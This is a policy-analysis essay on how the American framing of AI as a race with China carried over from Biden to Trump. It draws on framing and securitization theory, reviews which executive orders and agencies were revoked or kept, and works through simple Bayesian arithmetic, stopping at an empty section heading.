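# The China-rivalry framing of AI from Biden to Trump

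## The rivalry framing and the two administrations compared

Officials in Washington talk about artificial intelligence (AI) in two main ways. In the rivalry framing, AI is mainly a contest with China that the United States must win, while in the safety framing it is mainly a source of risks, some common to every country, that governments should reduce. President Joe Biden, a Democrat who held office from 2021 to January 2025, used both framings, sometimes within a few sentences. His Republican successor, Donald Trump, dropped much of the safety language and kept the rivalry framing.

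On 13 January 2025, Biden urged Trump to continue his work on AI and keep the American lead, according to Michigan Public (2025). Two days later, in his *Farewell Address to the Nation* (2025), he warned that AI without safeguards could threaten people's rights and privacy, and added that "America – not China – must lead the world in the development of AI", as ABC 17 News reported. On 20 January, his first day in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's main order on AI. This was one of 78 revocations in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), where Trump's stated reasons concern diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but not AI. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global AI dominance (quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers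 to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*).

Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of taking office, then restated Biden's main foreign-policy aim within the week. The aim may have survived the change of party because of pressure from China's rise, or because many of the same agencies and industries remain when presidents leave. The two presidents may also have agreed. Distinguishing these explanations requires some care in defining terms.

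### What a framing is

*Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines framing an issue as selecting some aspects of it and making them more noticeable, so as to promote a view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it and how to treat it. Entman's example is American news during the cold war, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, "atheistic aggression" as the moral judgment, and American support for the other side as the remedy. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000), a review of research on protest movements, groups the problem and the blame together as diagnosis and treats the proposed solution separately. For government policy, three parts are enough: the problem, its cause (including the moral judgment), and the solution.

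| | Rivalry framing | Safety framing |
|---|---|---|
| What is the problem? | The United States could lose its lead in AI to China | AI systems could do serious harm, some of it across borders |
| Who is to blame? | China's government, and anyone at home who slows American firms down | Developers who release systems too early, people who misuse them, and the race itself |
| What should be done? | Build faster, keep the best chips from China, win foreign customers | Test systems, set standards, agree on limits with other countries, rivals included |

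The middle row is the hardest to explain. Benford and Snow point out that people who agree on a problem often disagree about who caused it. Peace groups in the 1980s, for example, split over whether to blame the nuclear threat on the arms industry, capitalism, one superpower or both. In 2024, both American parties feared falling behind China, but Republicans complained in their platform that Biden's order "hinders AI Innovation", a line that the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in the Trump Administration and Congress after the 2024 Elections* quotes. The order's critics saw it as one of the things holding America back, so revoking it could itself be a way to compete with China. This explains only part of the revocation, since Republicans also objected to the order's "Radical Leftwing ideas".

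*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a good example of the safety framing, focuses on the same two countries as the rivalry framing but proposes the opposite remedy. It argues that China and the United States both have a vital interest in averting a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is on.

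Entman cites an experiment on how much wording can change a decision. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with the same average result. When people were told that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it. When they were told instead that 400 people would die under it, 22 percent chose it. Those percentages probably don't apply to officials in Washington, who hear several framings at once and have staff to argue about them. Entman also warns that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee that it influences readers.

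His point about omission applies better to AI. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American elites argued over whether to attack Iraq soon or try sanctions first, and they tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A debate over how to beat China in AI can be just as fierce and narrow if nobody in it asks whether to race.

One policy can also fit both the safety and rivalry framings. For example, a government laboratory might test new AI models to see whether they would help someone make a biological weapon. The safety reason is that an engineered disease would kill people everywhere, whoever built the model. The rivalry reason for the same test is that a hostile state could steal the model, or that foreign customers will prefer American products that have passed a test.

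*What’s Next for U.S. AI Policy?* (Sahu and Mohanty, 2024) makes this switch in defending the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced models. It argues that keeping the institute made sense on "America First" grounds because institutes in Britain, the European Union or Singapore might otherwise assess American models. The Washington Examiner's *Feds’ approach to AI could change significantly in the next Trump administration* reports that large companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, told Congress that having the institute's work done in the United States was a global advantage. The continuation of a safety test under a new government is therefore weak evidence that the safety framing also continued.

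### Securitization

Scholars of AI and China often use a stronger term, "securitization". Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the concept its standard form in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) sets out its parts. A speaker with authority, such as a minister, declares that something valuable faces a threat to its existence. The valuable thing is often the state, but it can be an economy, a community or a species. The declaration is only a "securitizing move" until an audience, which may be the public or a political or military elite, accepts it. Acceptance then legitimates exceptional measures, which the book describes as going "beyond rules that would otherwise bind" (quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*).

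The size of a danger does not determine whether governments use it to justify exceptional measures. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks, yet governments have used terrorism since 2001 to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

In the case of AI, the speaker is a president or cabinet member, the threat is a Chinese lead, and the audience is Congress, companies, allies and voters. The exceptional measure is harder to identify. The obvious candidate is export controls, which either require a licence to sell advanced chips and the machines that make them abroad or forbid the sale. These controls cost American firms money and annoy allies, but officials issue them under ordinary statutes, with published texts and compliance dates. By the strict standard of 1998, they look much like normal politics. Some later scholars also count routine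 bureaucratic practice as securitization, a definition that would cover the controls but also almost any other security policy.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) suggests a different candidate, the decision not to regulate AI. It argues that when policymakers treat AI leadership and national security as the same thing, choices with several legitimate answers become yes-or-no questions of national survival, and the case against regulation becomes almost irresistible. Its evidence includes letters that companies such as Anthropic and Amazon sent the government in 2025 about its coming AI plan. The letters show what firms expected officials to find persuasive, but not that those officials would otherwise have regulated AI.

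Biden's order on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, Executive Order 14110, also rested partly on emergency powers, so their use is not limited to the rivalry framing. Trump reported the order's end to Congress in March 2025 under the National Emergencies Act. According to the White House letter, Biden's order had amended a 2015 declaration of emergency over cyberattacks.

Even successful securitization does not determine what a government will then do. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps which terms occur close together in American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, "safety" occurs near "robustness" and "reliability". In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, is closest to "stability". The same vocabulary thus refers to an engineering property in Washington and social order in Beijing.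 Because the study pools the American texts from the whole period, it cannot show what changed in January 2025. But administrations, like countries, can use the same word for different policies.

### Words, goals, instruments and institutions

When a government changes hands, its words, goals, instruments and institutions can each continue or change independently. Words are the terms officials use in speeches and documents. Goals are the outcomes they seek. Instruments are the means they use, such as executive orders, export licences, subsidies and agreements with other states. Institutions are the bodies that do the work, with their staff, budgets and legal mandates.

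In early 2025, the Trump administration kept the Biden administration's goal of American leadership in AI. That goal predated Biden. Trump's 2019 AI order had already called continued American leadership in the technology "of paramount importance" to economic and national security. Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, but this did not abolish the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, explained that the Commerce Department had created the institute under powers that predated the order, so the institute survived the revocation but was left vulnerable.

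The terminology also changed. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) finds considerable continuity across three administrations and identifies the new team's avoidance of the term "safety" as the notable shift. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that Kara Frederick, who became a special assistant to Trump, had said the term "AI safety" was poisoned. She did not oppose all guardrails, and doubted that a "Wild West" had worked elsewhere in technology. In June 2025 AISI was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

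People who disagree about whether policy "continued" are often looking at different parts of it. FPRI (2024), a Philadelphia think tank, found substantive continuity in AI policy instruments from 2017 to 2024 "despite rhetoric to the contrary". The Diplomat (2025) also found continuity in instruments, in this case Washington's turn to industrial policy. Someone who read only the two presidents' statements on American leadership would find continuity too, but would miss that Trump had cancelled Biden's main executive order on AI.

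### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2026

The dates of the two revocations below come from CounselStack, an online edition of US law. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Ensuring a National Policy Framework”* (2025) lists the orders of late 2025, and QOSHE's *Trump’s New AI Order Raises the Stakes in China-US Tech Competition* (2026) covers the mid-2026 order. Trump revoked Biden's order three days before issuing Executive Order 14179, though some accounts, including The Diplomat's, credit that order with the revocation.

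- 7 October 2022: The Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110; the announcement of AISI follows within days.
- 1 November 2023: Britain opens the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park.
- 14 May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold their first formal talks on AI, in Geneva.
- 24 October 2024: Biden signs a National Security Memorandum on AI.
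- 5 November 2024: Trump wins the presidential election.
- 16 November 2024: Biden and Xi Jinping affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- 13 January 2025: The Biden administration issues a rule controlling advanced chips and AI models, on "AI diffusion".
- 14 January 2025: Biden signs an order on AI infrastructure.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes Executive Order 14110.
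- 23 January 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which calls for an AI plan within 180 days.
- 11 February 2025: Vice President JD Vance speaks at the Paris AI summit.
- 13 May 2025: The Commerce Department announces the end of the diffusion rule.
- June 2025: AISI becomes CAISI.
- 23 July 2025: The White House publishes "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan"; Trump revokes Biden's infrastructure order.
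- November 2025: Trump launches the Genesis Mission, a programme for AI in science.
- 8 December 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs an order seeking a single national policy framework for AI.
- By 3 June 2026: Trump issues a further executive order on AI.
- November 2026: Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen.

### What observers expected

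Few specialists expected the 2024 election to change the goal of keeping the American lead in AI. Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024), published just before the vote, predicted that this would be a central aim whether Kamala Harris or Trump won, but that the two would differ over means, from competition law to the handling of allies. It added that talk of safety might give way to talk of security.

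Sahu and Mohanty, writing for the Carnegie Endowment's Indian centre in December, expected Trump to repeal Executive Order 14110 but support the broad goals of Biden's memorandum of October 2024. The Middle East Institute also saw competition with China as the point of continuity between that memorandum and Trump. Just Security, a law and policy journal, judged that change might be "more evolutionary than revolutionary" because hundreds of departments and agencies had built up AI rules and habits, some dating from Trump's first term, that no president could easily dismantle. It still expected a harder line on China, and proposed the Paris summit as a test of whether there would also be any cooperation with Beijing.

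Forecasters disagreed about AISI's future. Sahu and Mohanty thought its position was secure because both parties supported it, the Washington Examiner listed it as a "possible casualty", and the R Street Institute left open what would happen to it. Most forecasters, including the American Action Forum, expected controls on technology for China to tighten. That forecast has proved the least accurate, given the H200 decision of December 2025.

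Chatham House correctly forecast that the goal would last, without knowing who would win the election. The forecast is therefore some evidence that the goal depended little on which candidate won. But Trump had signed an order on American leadership in AI in 2019, and Harris was Biden's vice president. A forecaster could have reached the same answer from their records alone, without any view about lasting pressures on whoever holds the office.

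## What a change of party can show about causes

A change of party offers a rough test of what causes a policy. A policy that depends on the party in power should change when the other party takes the presidency. If the policy persists, something both parties share probably helps keep it in place.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, proposed a test of this kind in *President Trump and IR Theory* (2017), just before Trump first took office. Scholars of international politics cannot run experiments, he wrote, but the United States was about to come close to one. It would have a president whose views on foreign policy differed radically from those of his predecessors, while much of the outside world stayed the same. If Trump carried out his programme, that would favour theories in which individual leaders matter, whereas if he ended up acting like earlier presidents,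 that would favour theories that stress constraints.

For AI in 2025, the inference has five steps:

1. Before January 2025, a Democratic administration described AI as a contest with China that the United States must win.
2. If that description came from something peculiar to Democrats, a Republican administration should have dropped it.
3. The Republican administration kept it.
4. So the description probably did not come from something peculiar to Democrats.
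5. So causes common to both administrations gain support.

The fifth step is weaker than it looks, because the two administrations faced the same China, dealt with the same chip industry and worked through the same departments. The two presidents may also simply have liked the same idea. That would be a common cause but not a structural one, since a structural cause would push most officeholders the same way whatever their party or personal views.

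Jervis also saw that the test works only if the new president wants something different. Trump's statements in the weeks after the 2016 election suggested that he held some of his views weakly, and a president who gives up an opinion he barely held tells us little about how strong the constraints on him are. This problem is worse in the AI case. Trump had wanted American leadership in AI since his first term, and he did not campaign in 2024 on ending the contest with China, so we can't tell how strongly constraints would have held him if he had tried to change course.

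### Why American foreign policy tends to persist

Structural realists in international relations explain what states do mainly by the distribution of power between them. Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo, in the roundtable that opens with Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, compare the states in this theory to billiard balls. A state's internal affairs, including who leads it, matter far less in this theory than its relative military and economic strength. On this view, any American president who faced a rival as strong as China would treat an important technology as a contest.

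A year before the 2024 election, Berkeley political scientist Michaela Mattes expected "quite a bit of continuity on China" whoever won, because China was the main challenger that any president would have to worry about (*Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed*, 2023).

Patrick Porter, a British scholar of strategy, gives more weight to habit. Porter (2018), in *Why U.S. Grand Strategy has not Changed*, asks why the United States kept seeking "primacy", an unrivalled position of military and economic dominance, through the Iraq war and the 2008 financial crisis. He argues that American wealth and arms make primacy possible, while the foreign policy establishment makes it seem the natural choice. Ben Rhodes, an adviser to President Barack Obama, nicknamed this establishment the "Blob". Its members move between government, think tanks, universities and company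 boards, and they seldom question whether to pursue primacy, though they often debate how.

International Security's *How the U.S. Foreign Policy Establishment Constrains American Grand Strategy*, a short version of Porter's argument, explains how these habits persist after elections. A new president has to fill senior posts, but experienced candidates mostly defend existing policy, outsiders may be incompetent, and a mixture of the two may be incoherent. Bill Clinton, for example, promised change in 1992, as the Soviet threat disappeared, but had little interest in grand strategy. His administration kept far more military power than defence required, enlarged NATO after little debate and confronted China over Taiwan. If AI policy follows the same habits, officials will debate which chips China may buy but seldom question whether AI is a race.

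In *Forum 26 (2021) on Robert Jervis*, which discusses Jervis's criticism of similar theories, Saunders, Cohen and colleagues disagree about whether such an establishment exists. Raphael Cohen of the RAND Corporation denies that there is a "Blob", since foreign policy experts hold every possible view on any hard question, including how to approach China's rise. Jervis objects that to show an establishment caused a policy, one needs to know what the country would have done without it, and no other country resembles the United States closely enough for a comparison. He suspects that the United States may simply have behaved as great powers do. The same objection applies to the claim that Washington's experts produced the rivalry framing, because no one knows how the United States would have approached China without them.

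It is also fairly common for foreign policy to persist when leaders change. In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) examined military alliances, votes in the UN General Assembly, economic sanctions and trade, using about a century of data. They found more change when a new leader relied on different social groups than the previous leader did. But democracies were at least as stable as other states, and often more so, except in trade.

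Mattes gives two reasons why a democracy's foreign policy can stay the same under a new leader. A democratic leader needs a very large coalition, so one leader's supporters overlap with the next one's, and the new leader often wants similar policies. When the new leader does want change, legislatures, courts and officials can block or slow it. If American foreign policy usually continues under a new president for these reasons, one more case of continuity doesn't require an explanation specific to AI, or even to China.

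Mattes worried that polarization could weaken this stability, since parties might start undoing each other's work just for the sake of it. Trump's first-day revocations look a lot like what she feared. The rivalry framing's survival is somewhat more impressive in this climate than it would have been in a calmer one.

### When presidents make a difference

Political scientists who study leaders mostly ask when leaders matter rather than whether they do. Dyson, of the University of Connecticut, argues that they matter least in routine business, where one officeholder acts much like another, and in dire emergencies, where everyone would respond the same way. Between these extremes are situations with several reasonable options, where different leaders will often choose differently.

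Presidents seem to have had some room to choose their AI policy in early 2025. Washington could race, regulate, negotiate with Beijing or combine these approaches, and no emergency had forced it to choose one. The personal views of Biden and Trump could therefore have mattered a good deal, so it is harder to dismiss the possibility that they simply agreed.

The results of Trump's first term, which Jervis (2021) calls mixed in *The Trump Experiment Revisited*, support the same conclusion. Trump overrode powerful business interests on tariffs and immigration because he cared about both subjects and appointed people who shared his views. He did not get his way on NATO, which Jervis attributes less to outside pressure than to Trump's failure to appoint top officials who agreed with him. Change was easiest when it required only a signature, as with leaving the World Health Organization.

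Jervis did not count Trump's harder line on China as a test of what a president can do against resistance. Much of the bureaucracy supported that line, especially in the Pentagon, and so did a large part of the Democratic Party.

Trump's second term is a better test, as Porter anticipated. In War on the Rocks' *Crisis and Conviction* (2018), Porter called Trump "a live experiment" for his theory and guessed that Trump might break the pattern if re-elected, because he would not have to face the voters again and might hire inexperienced outsiders who shared his outlook. Porter thought a fundamental change would also require a major shock, such as a financial collapse.

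*One battle after another*, a 2026 paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations think tank, describes how Trump cut down the National Security Council, the White House body that used to coordinate foreign policy. In May 2025 he dismissed his national security adviser and many senior policy staff. The administration also purged or sidelined many of the Republican hawks who believe in American primacy. In July 2025 the White House still published an AI plan called "Winning the Race". The rivalry framing had survived the loss of a good part of the establishment that Porter holds responsible for continuity. This counts against a narrow version of the establishment explanation, one about national security staff, but a broader version could still hold because Congress, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department remained in place.

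ECFR also describes Trump as notably dovish towards China and keen on deals with Xi. On that account, his own views differ somewhat from the rivalry framing, as Jervis's test requires. But the paper's main theme is Trump's fixation on visible "wins", and a race that America can win may have suited him very well.

### The rival explanations

Four different things could explain why the rivalry framing persisted. The first is international structure, meaning the distribution of power between states and the pressure it creates. The second is domestic structure, meaning lasting features of American politics, including Porter's establishment. The third is that the two presidents agreed, and the fourth is that one imitated the other.

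| Explanation | Why the framing would persist | What else to expect in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| International structure | China is strong enough to worry any president | Restrictions on China persist along with the words, and change when China's strength changes |
| Domestic structure | The same agencies, laws, coalitions and industries surround every president | Policies with such backing persist, and weaken if their backers lose power |
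| Agreement | Biden and Trump happened to hold the same view | Policy changes wherever the two men differ |
| Imitation | Biden took over a line that Trump had begun, and Trump then resumed it | What Trump started persists, and what Biden added goes |

All four explanations lead us to expect that the framing would persist, so its persistence doesn't help us choose between them. The right-hand column is more useful. By mid-2025 Trump had cancelled Biden's orders on AI safety and AI infrastructure and his AI diffusion rule, while keeping the goal of AI leadership that Trump himself had set in 2019. Imitation and agreement both fit this pattern well. A simple version of the international structure explanation has trouble accounting for Trump's decision in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, since China had not become noticeably weaker in the meantime.

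International and domestic structure are especially hard to tell apart as causes. Jervis foresaw this in 2017, noting that the bureaucracy and the external environment both push towards continuity. He hoped that particular events would help to distinguish them. The shrinking of the National Security Council is one such event, because it changed part of the domestic structure without changing China's power.

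### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how far the survival of the framing should change anyone's mind. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose at first that there are only two explanations, structural causes and coincident leaders. "Coincident leaders" means that the framing depends on who is president, and these two presidents may or may not happen to agree. The framing has a 0.9 probability of surviving the change of party under structural causes and a 0.6 probability under coincident leaders. An observer in 2024 thinks the two explanations are equally likely.

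Now imagine 200 such handovers, 100 with structural causes and 100 with coincident leaders. The framing survives in 90 of the structural cases and 60 of the others, which makes 150 survivals. Structural causes account for 90 of those 150, or 60 percent. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same result in one line:

odds after = odds before × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) = 1 × 1.5 = 1.5

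Odds of 1.5 to 1 equal a probability of 60 percent, only ten points above the observer's starting 50 percent. The increase is small because the framing was also more likely than not to survive if the two leaders merely happened to share it.

If the framing had disappeared in 2025, the observer's probability of structural causes would have fallen to 20 percent, because the framing disappears in 10 of the structural cases and 40 of the others. The test could lower that probability a lot but raise it only a little.

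Even the ten-point rise may be too large. An observer who knew about Trump's 2019 order would have expected him to agree with Biden about American leadership, and might have set the second probability at 0.8 instead of 0.6. The odds would then be 0.9 to 0.8, and the probability of structural causes would rise to only 53 percent.

The resulting probability of structural causes is lower still when imitation is included as a third explanation. Suppose structural causes, coincident leaders and imitation each start with a probability of one third, and the framing has a 0.9 chance of surviving under structural causes or imitation and a 0.6 chance under coincident leaders. Its survival then raises the probabilities of structural causes and imitation equally, from 33 percent to 37.5 percent each (0.9 divided by the sum of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9). Similarly, if international and domestic structure both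 make survival 90 percent likely, the framing's survival does not change their relative odds.

### Other weaknesses of the test

The handover of January 2025 is a single case, so researchers can't average out the effects of personality and timing as they could with many handovers. Comparing Biden with Trump is also different from comparing their parties, because another Republican might have been more hostile to China than Trump, or less interested in AI.

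The leading AI companies, the chip designers and most members of Congress stayed the same when the president changed, so less changed than the phrase "change of party" suggests. This is a serious problem for testing whether international structure explains the framing, because the companies and Congress could have sustained the framing without any pressure from China. If the explanation being tested is domestic structure, the companies and Congress are part of the proposed cause.

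The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model, on the day of Trump's inauguration. When his officials talked about China, they may therefore have been reacting to that release rather than continuing an earlier framing.

How the framing is defined also matters. If any mention of China or American leadership counts as rivalry framing, almost every administration will show continuity. Suppose that, under this loose definition, the framing has a 0.98 chance of surviving a change of party if its causes are structural, and a 0.95 chance if successive leaders merely happen to favor it. Seeing it survive would then raise an observer's confidence in structural causes only from 50 percent to about 51.

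A definition of the rivalry framing is useful only if some national strategies could fall outside it, and the words "mainly" and "must win" make that possible. A strategy would fall outside it if it treated China chiefly as a partner in reducing AI risks, or if it presented AI chiefly as a matter of jobs and consumer protection.

### Safety and climate as comparisons

Comparing the rivalry framing with policies that did change makes the test stronger. The safety framing is the closest comparison. It concerned the same technology, companies and departments and went through the same handover, yet the new administration dropped much of it. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* illustrates the change with Vice President JD Vance's statement that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

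This makes general inertia a poor explanation, because officials who were only repeating what their predecessors said about AI would have repeated the language of safety too. The rivalry framing must have lasted for a reason that did not apply to the safety language.

Climate policy is a second comparison, and it covers more handovers. Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement in 2016. Trump took it out in his first term, Biden brought it back in 2021, and Trump ordered another withdrawal on 20 January 2025. The policy reversed after each of the three handovers between the parties, which shows that American policy on a worldwide problem can follow the party in power even when the problem has not changed.

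Difficulty can't explain why the rivalry framing lasted, because a president can change the way he talks about AI even more easily than he can leave an agreement. This is true even though the Paris Agreement may have been unusually easy to leave. Jervis observes that Trump managed the first withdrawal without much difficulty, and that its effect on emissions was unclear because the significant changes came from deregulation at home. Difficulty could still help to explain why particular laws and agencies survived.

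Neither comparison shows much about whether the framing lasted because of structural causes or because the two presidents agreed. Policy on AI safety and climate changed because Biden and Trump disagreed about both, while the framing stayed in place under two presidents who agreed about competing with China. Structural causes could produce this pattern, but so could the presidents' own preferences.

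The comparisons are more helpful for suggesting which parts of domestic politics to examine. Climate divides the two parties' supporters, while toughness on China attracts voters in both. Mattes similarly attributes Biden's continuity with Trump on trade partly to their competition for the same blue-collar workers. An overlap between coalitions would count as domestic structure, and it would put pressure on even a president who had no strong opinion about China.

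### The handover of 2021

The presidency had also changed parties four years earlier, from Trump to Biden, which gives a second case in the opposite direction. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Technology Policy*, written before the 2024 election, compares the two presidents' records on AI and quantum technology, which uses the physics of very small particles for computing, sensing and communication.

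Biden built on Trump's work in both AI and quantum science. Trump signed an order on trustworthy AI in government in December 2020, and Biden's administration launched a website in May 2021 to inform the public about federal work on the subject. Trump signed the National Quantum Initiative Act in 2018, which authorized $1.2 billion over five years. Biden later moved the initiative's advisory committee directly under the White House.

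Biden went further than Trump had on China. His chip controls of October 2022 relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods that other countries make with American technology. The Trump administration had already used this rule against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In August 2023 Biden also ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese chips, AI and quantum technology. The institute considers it plausible that these measures are part of a containment strategy that took shape under Trump.

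The two presidents differed over cooperation with allies and over how much the government should ask of AI companies. Biden's October 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to require developers of the largest models to test them and report the results. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thought that Trump might repeal this requirement if he returned to office, but expected export controls to continue under either president. It therefore expected Trump to keep the policy he had begun and thought he might drop the one Biden had added, as the imitation explanation would suggest.

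A president can keep a predecessor's hard line without admiring it, because dropping it would be too difficult legally or politically. Jervis describes how Trump and his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, tried in their last months to make their foreign policy hard to reverse. Some of their measures, such as new sanctions on Iran under anti-terrorism laws, were legally difficult to undo. Others would merely expose Biden to the charge of weakness if he relaxed them.

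The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?* reports that studies of leadership in companies and laboratories have sometimes put a leader's influence at only 10 or 15 percent. It adds that even small choices can lead to very different outcomes when later decisions depend on earlier ones. If Trump's first term set the direction on China, both later handovers could show continuity even if China's power did not force it.

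However, imitation alone does not easily explain why Biden brought the United States back into the Paris agreement and the World Health Organization but kept the hard line on China. Jervis reported in 2021 that this line had support among Democrats and in the Pentagon, which suggests that Biden had his own reasons or pressures to continue it.

The same two presidents took part in both handovers, so the two are not independent evidence. If Biden and Trump agreed about China in 2021, they would very probably still agree in 2025. If the framing survived the first handover only because the two leaders happened to agree, its chance of surviving the second might therefore be 0.9, the same as under structural causes. The probability of structural causes would then stay at 60 percent. Treating the handovers as independent would instead raise the odds in the worked example to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, or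 69 percent.

A handover involving another president would be better evidence about causes. *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (DeFranco and Biersmith, 2024) summarizes Adam Thierer's research on the change from Obama to Trump in 2017. Thierer found that both administrations took a "light touch" towards regulating AI and put growth first. The wish to promote American AI has therefore survived a handover that Biden was not part of. But policy towards China became much harsher during Trump's first term, so the 2017 handover does not provide similar evidence that the rivalry framing persists across administrations.

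## Which orders and agencies were cancelled and which continued

If Trump was mainly resuming his own earlier China policy, he had little reason to keep Biden's additions. But if policies last because agencies and industries support them, some of those additions should have survived. Five of them can be checked in official texts.

| Biden's measure | Date | What the Trump administration did |
|---|---|---|
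| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | Revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute (AISI) | November 2023 | Renamed it and changed its duties in June 2025 |
| Budget office rules on federal AI use | March and September 2024 | Replaced them in April 2025 but kept much of their structure |
| National Security Memorandum on AI | October 2024 | Left it in force until June 2026, then replaced it |
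| Order on AI data centers | January 2025 | Revoked it in July 2025 but went on offering federal land |

A list of revocations makes the break look more complete than it was. All five lost their original titles, but much of the work continued under new documents, and some of the safety oversight that Trump had cancelled returned in 2026.

### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden's order gave federal agencies tasks on subjects as different as biological weapons, housing discrimination and visas for AI specialists. The most important provision for AI companies was a reporting requirement imposed under the Defense Production Act.

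Developers of the largest models had to tell the government what they were training or planned to train, who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find out what harm it can do. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

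The order defined "largest" by numbers, until the Commerce Department could write something better. A model counted if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, or 10^23 if it learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster counted if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. Dividing the general threshold for models by the one for clusters gives a sense of the scale:

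10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

At full theoretical speed, the smallest cluster subject to reporting would have needed almost twelve days to train the smallest general model subject to reporting. Real training runs well below full speed, so a month is a better guess. The reporting threshold for biology models was a thousand times lower because a fairly small specialised model might help someone design a pathogen.

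Under Biden's order, a company whose red-team tests went badly had to report the results but could then publish the model. The order did not create a licence for AI models or let officials stop a release. The Trump administration's criticism partly reflects these limits, because it concerns what might have come next. The Action Plan, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), objects that the order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

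By January 2025, the Commerce Department had begun to collect information from developers and had proposed a rule that would require them to report quarterly. It had also proposed that American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained powerful models. Neither rule was final when Biden left office. Other parts of the order were further along. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, had published guidance on the risks of generative AI. The National Science Foundation had opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics access to computing power. Many of the order's tasks were one-off jobs whose deadlines had already passed, and revoking the order did not in itself withdraw reports already published.

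### What the revocation changed

The revocation of Biden's order on 20 January did not automatically undo what agencies had done under it. Executive Order 14179, issued three days later, required three White House advisers, for science and technology, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security, to review every policy, rule and other action taken under the old order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any of their actions that were inconsistent with American AI dominance or an obstacle to it, as far as the law allowed. Until those changes were final, agencies were to grant whatever exemptions they could.

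This standard left officials a lot of discretion. The order, which never mentions China, defines the purpose of dominance as "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". An official who wanted to save a programme could probably connect it to one of those aims.

The clearest loss was the requirement that developers of the largest models send the government their test results, which ended when Trump revoked Biden's order. The revocation also removed the instruction behind the proposed rule on quarterly reports. The Defense Production Act, which Biden had used to impose the requirement, remained in force, so another president could impose it again.

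The Trump administration replaced the rules on the government's own use of AI but kept many of their requirements. Executive Order 14179 gave the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to revise two memoranda, M-24-10 on using AI and M-24-18 on buying it. M-24-10 had required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, publish lists of their AI systems and apply minimum safeguards to any system that could affect people's rights or safety. In April 2025, OMB replaced the two memoranda with M-25-21 and M-25-22. It merged the separate categories for rights and safety into one, "high-impact AI", and dropped the special duties to look for unequal effects on different groups. OMB kept the chief AI officers, the public lists, testing before use, impact assessments, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

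The Action Plan credits OMB with reducing "onerous rules imposed by the Biden Administration". In June 2025, however, FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* listed the government's approach to AI governance among the activities that had carried over from Biden. Both descriptions are fair, because some of the agencies' duties were gone but much of the paperwork remained the same. A year later, Trump told the national security agencies to keep their AI rules as consistent as appropriate with requirements like those in M-25-21, so a structure that began under Biden was spreading to the military and intelligence services.

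Several smaller initiatives continued. The Action Plan calls for more private computing power for the research resource pilot and for a "lean and sustainable" way of running it. It also assigns tasks to the council of chief AI officers and to a NIST consortium of companies and researchers that began as part of AISI's work. NIST's guide to managing AI risk, which predates Biden's order, also remained, though the plan asks NIST to delete the guide's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

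The surviving programmes help universities, companies or civil servants and require little of AI developers, while the reporting duty burdened a few powerful firms and had few organised defenders. This pattern fits the domestic structure explanation, but it fits the agreement explanation about as well, since Trump had no obvious reason to dislike cheap computing for scientists.

### The 2024 memorandum

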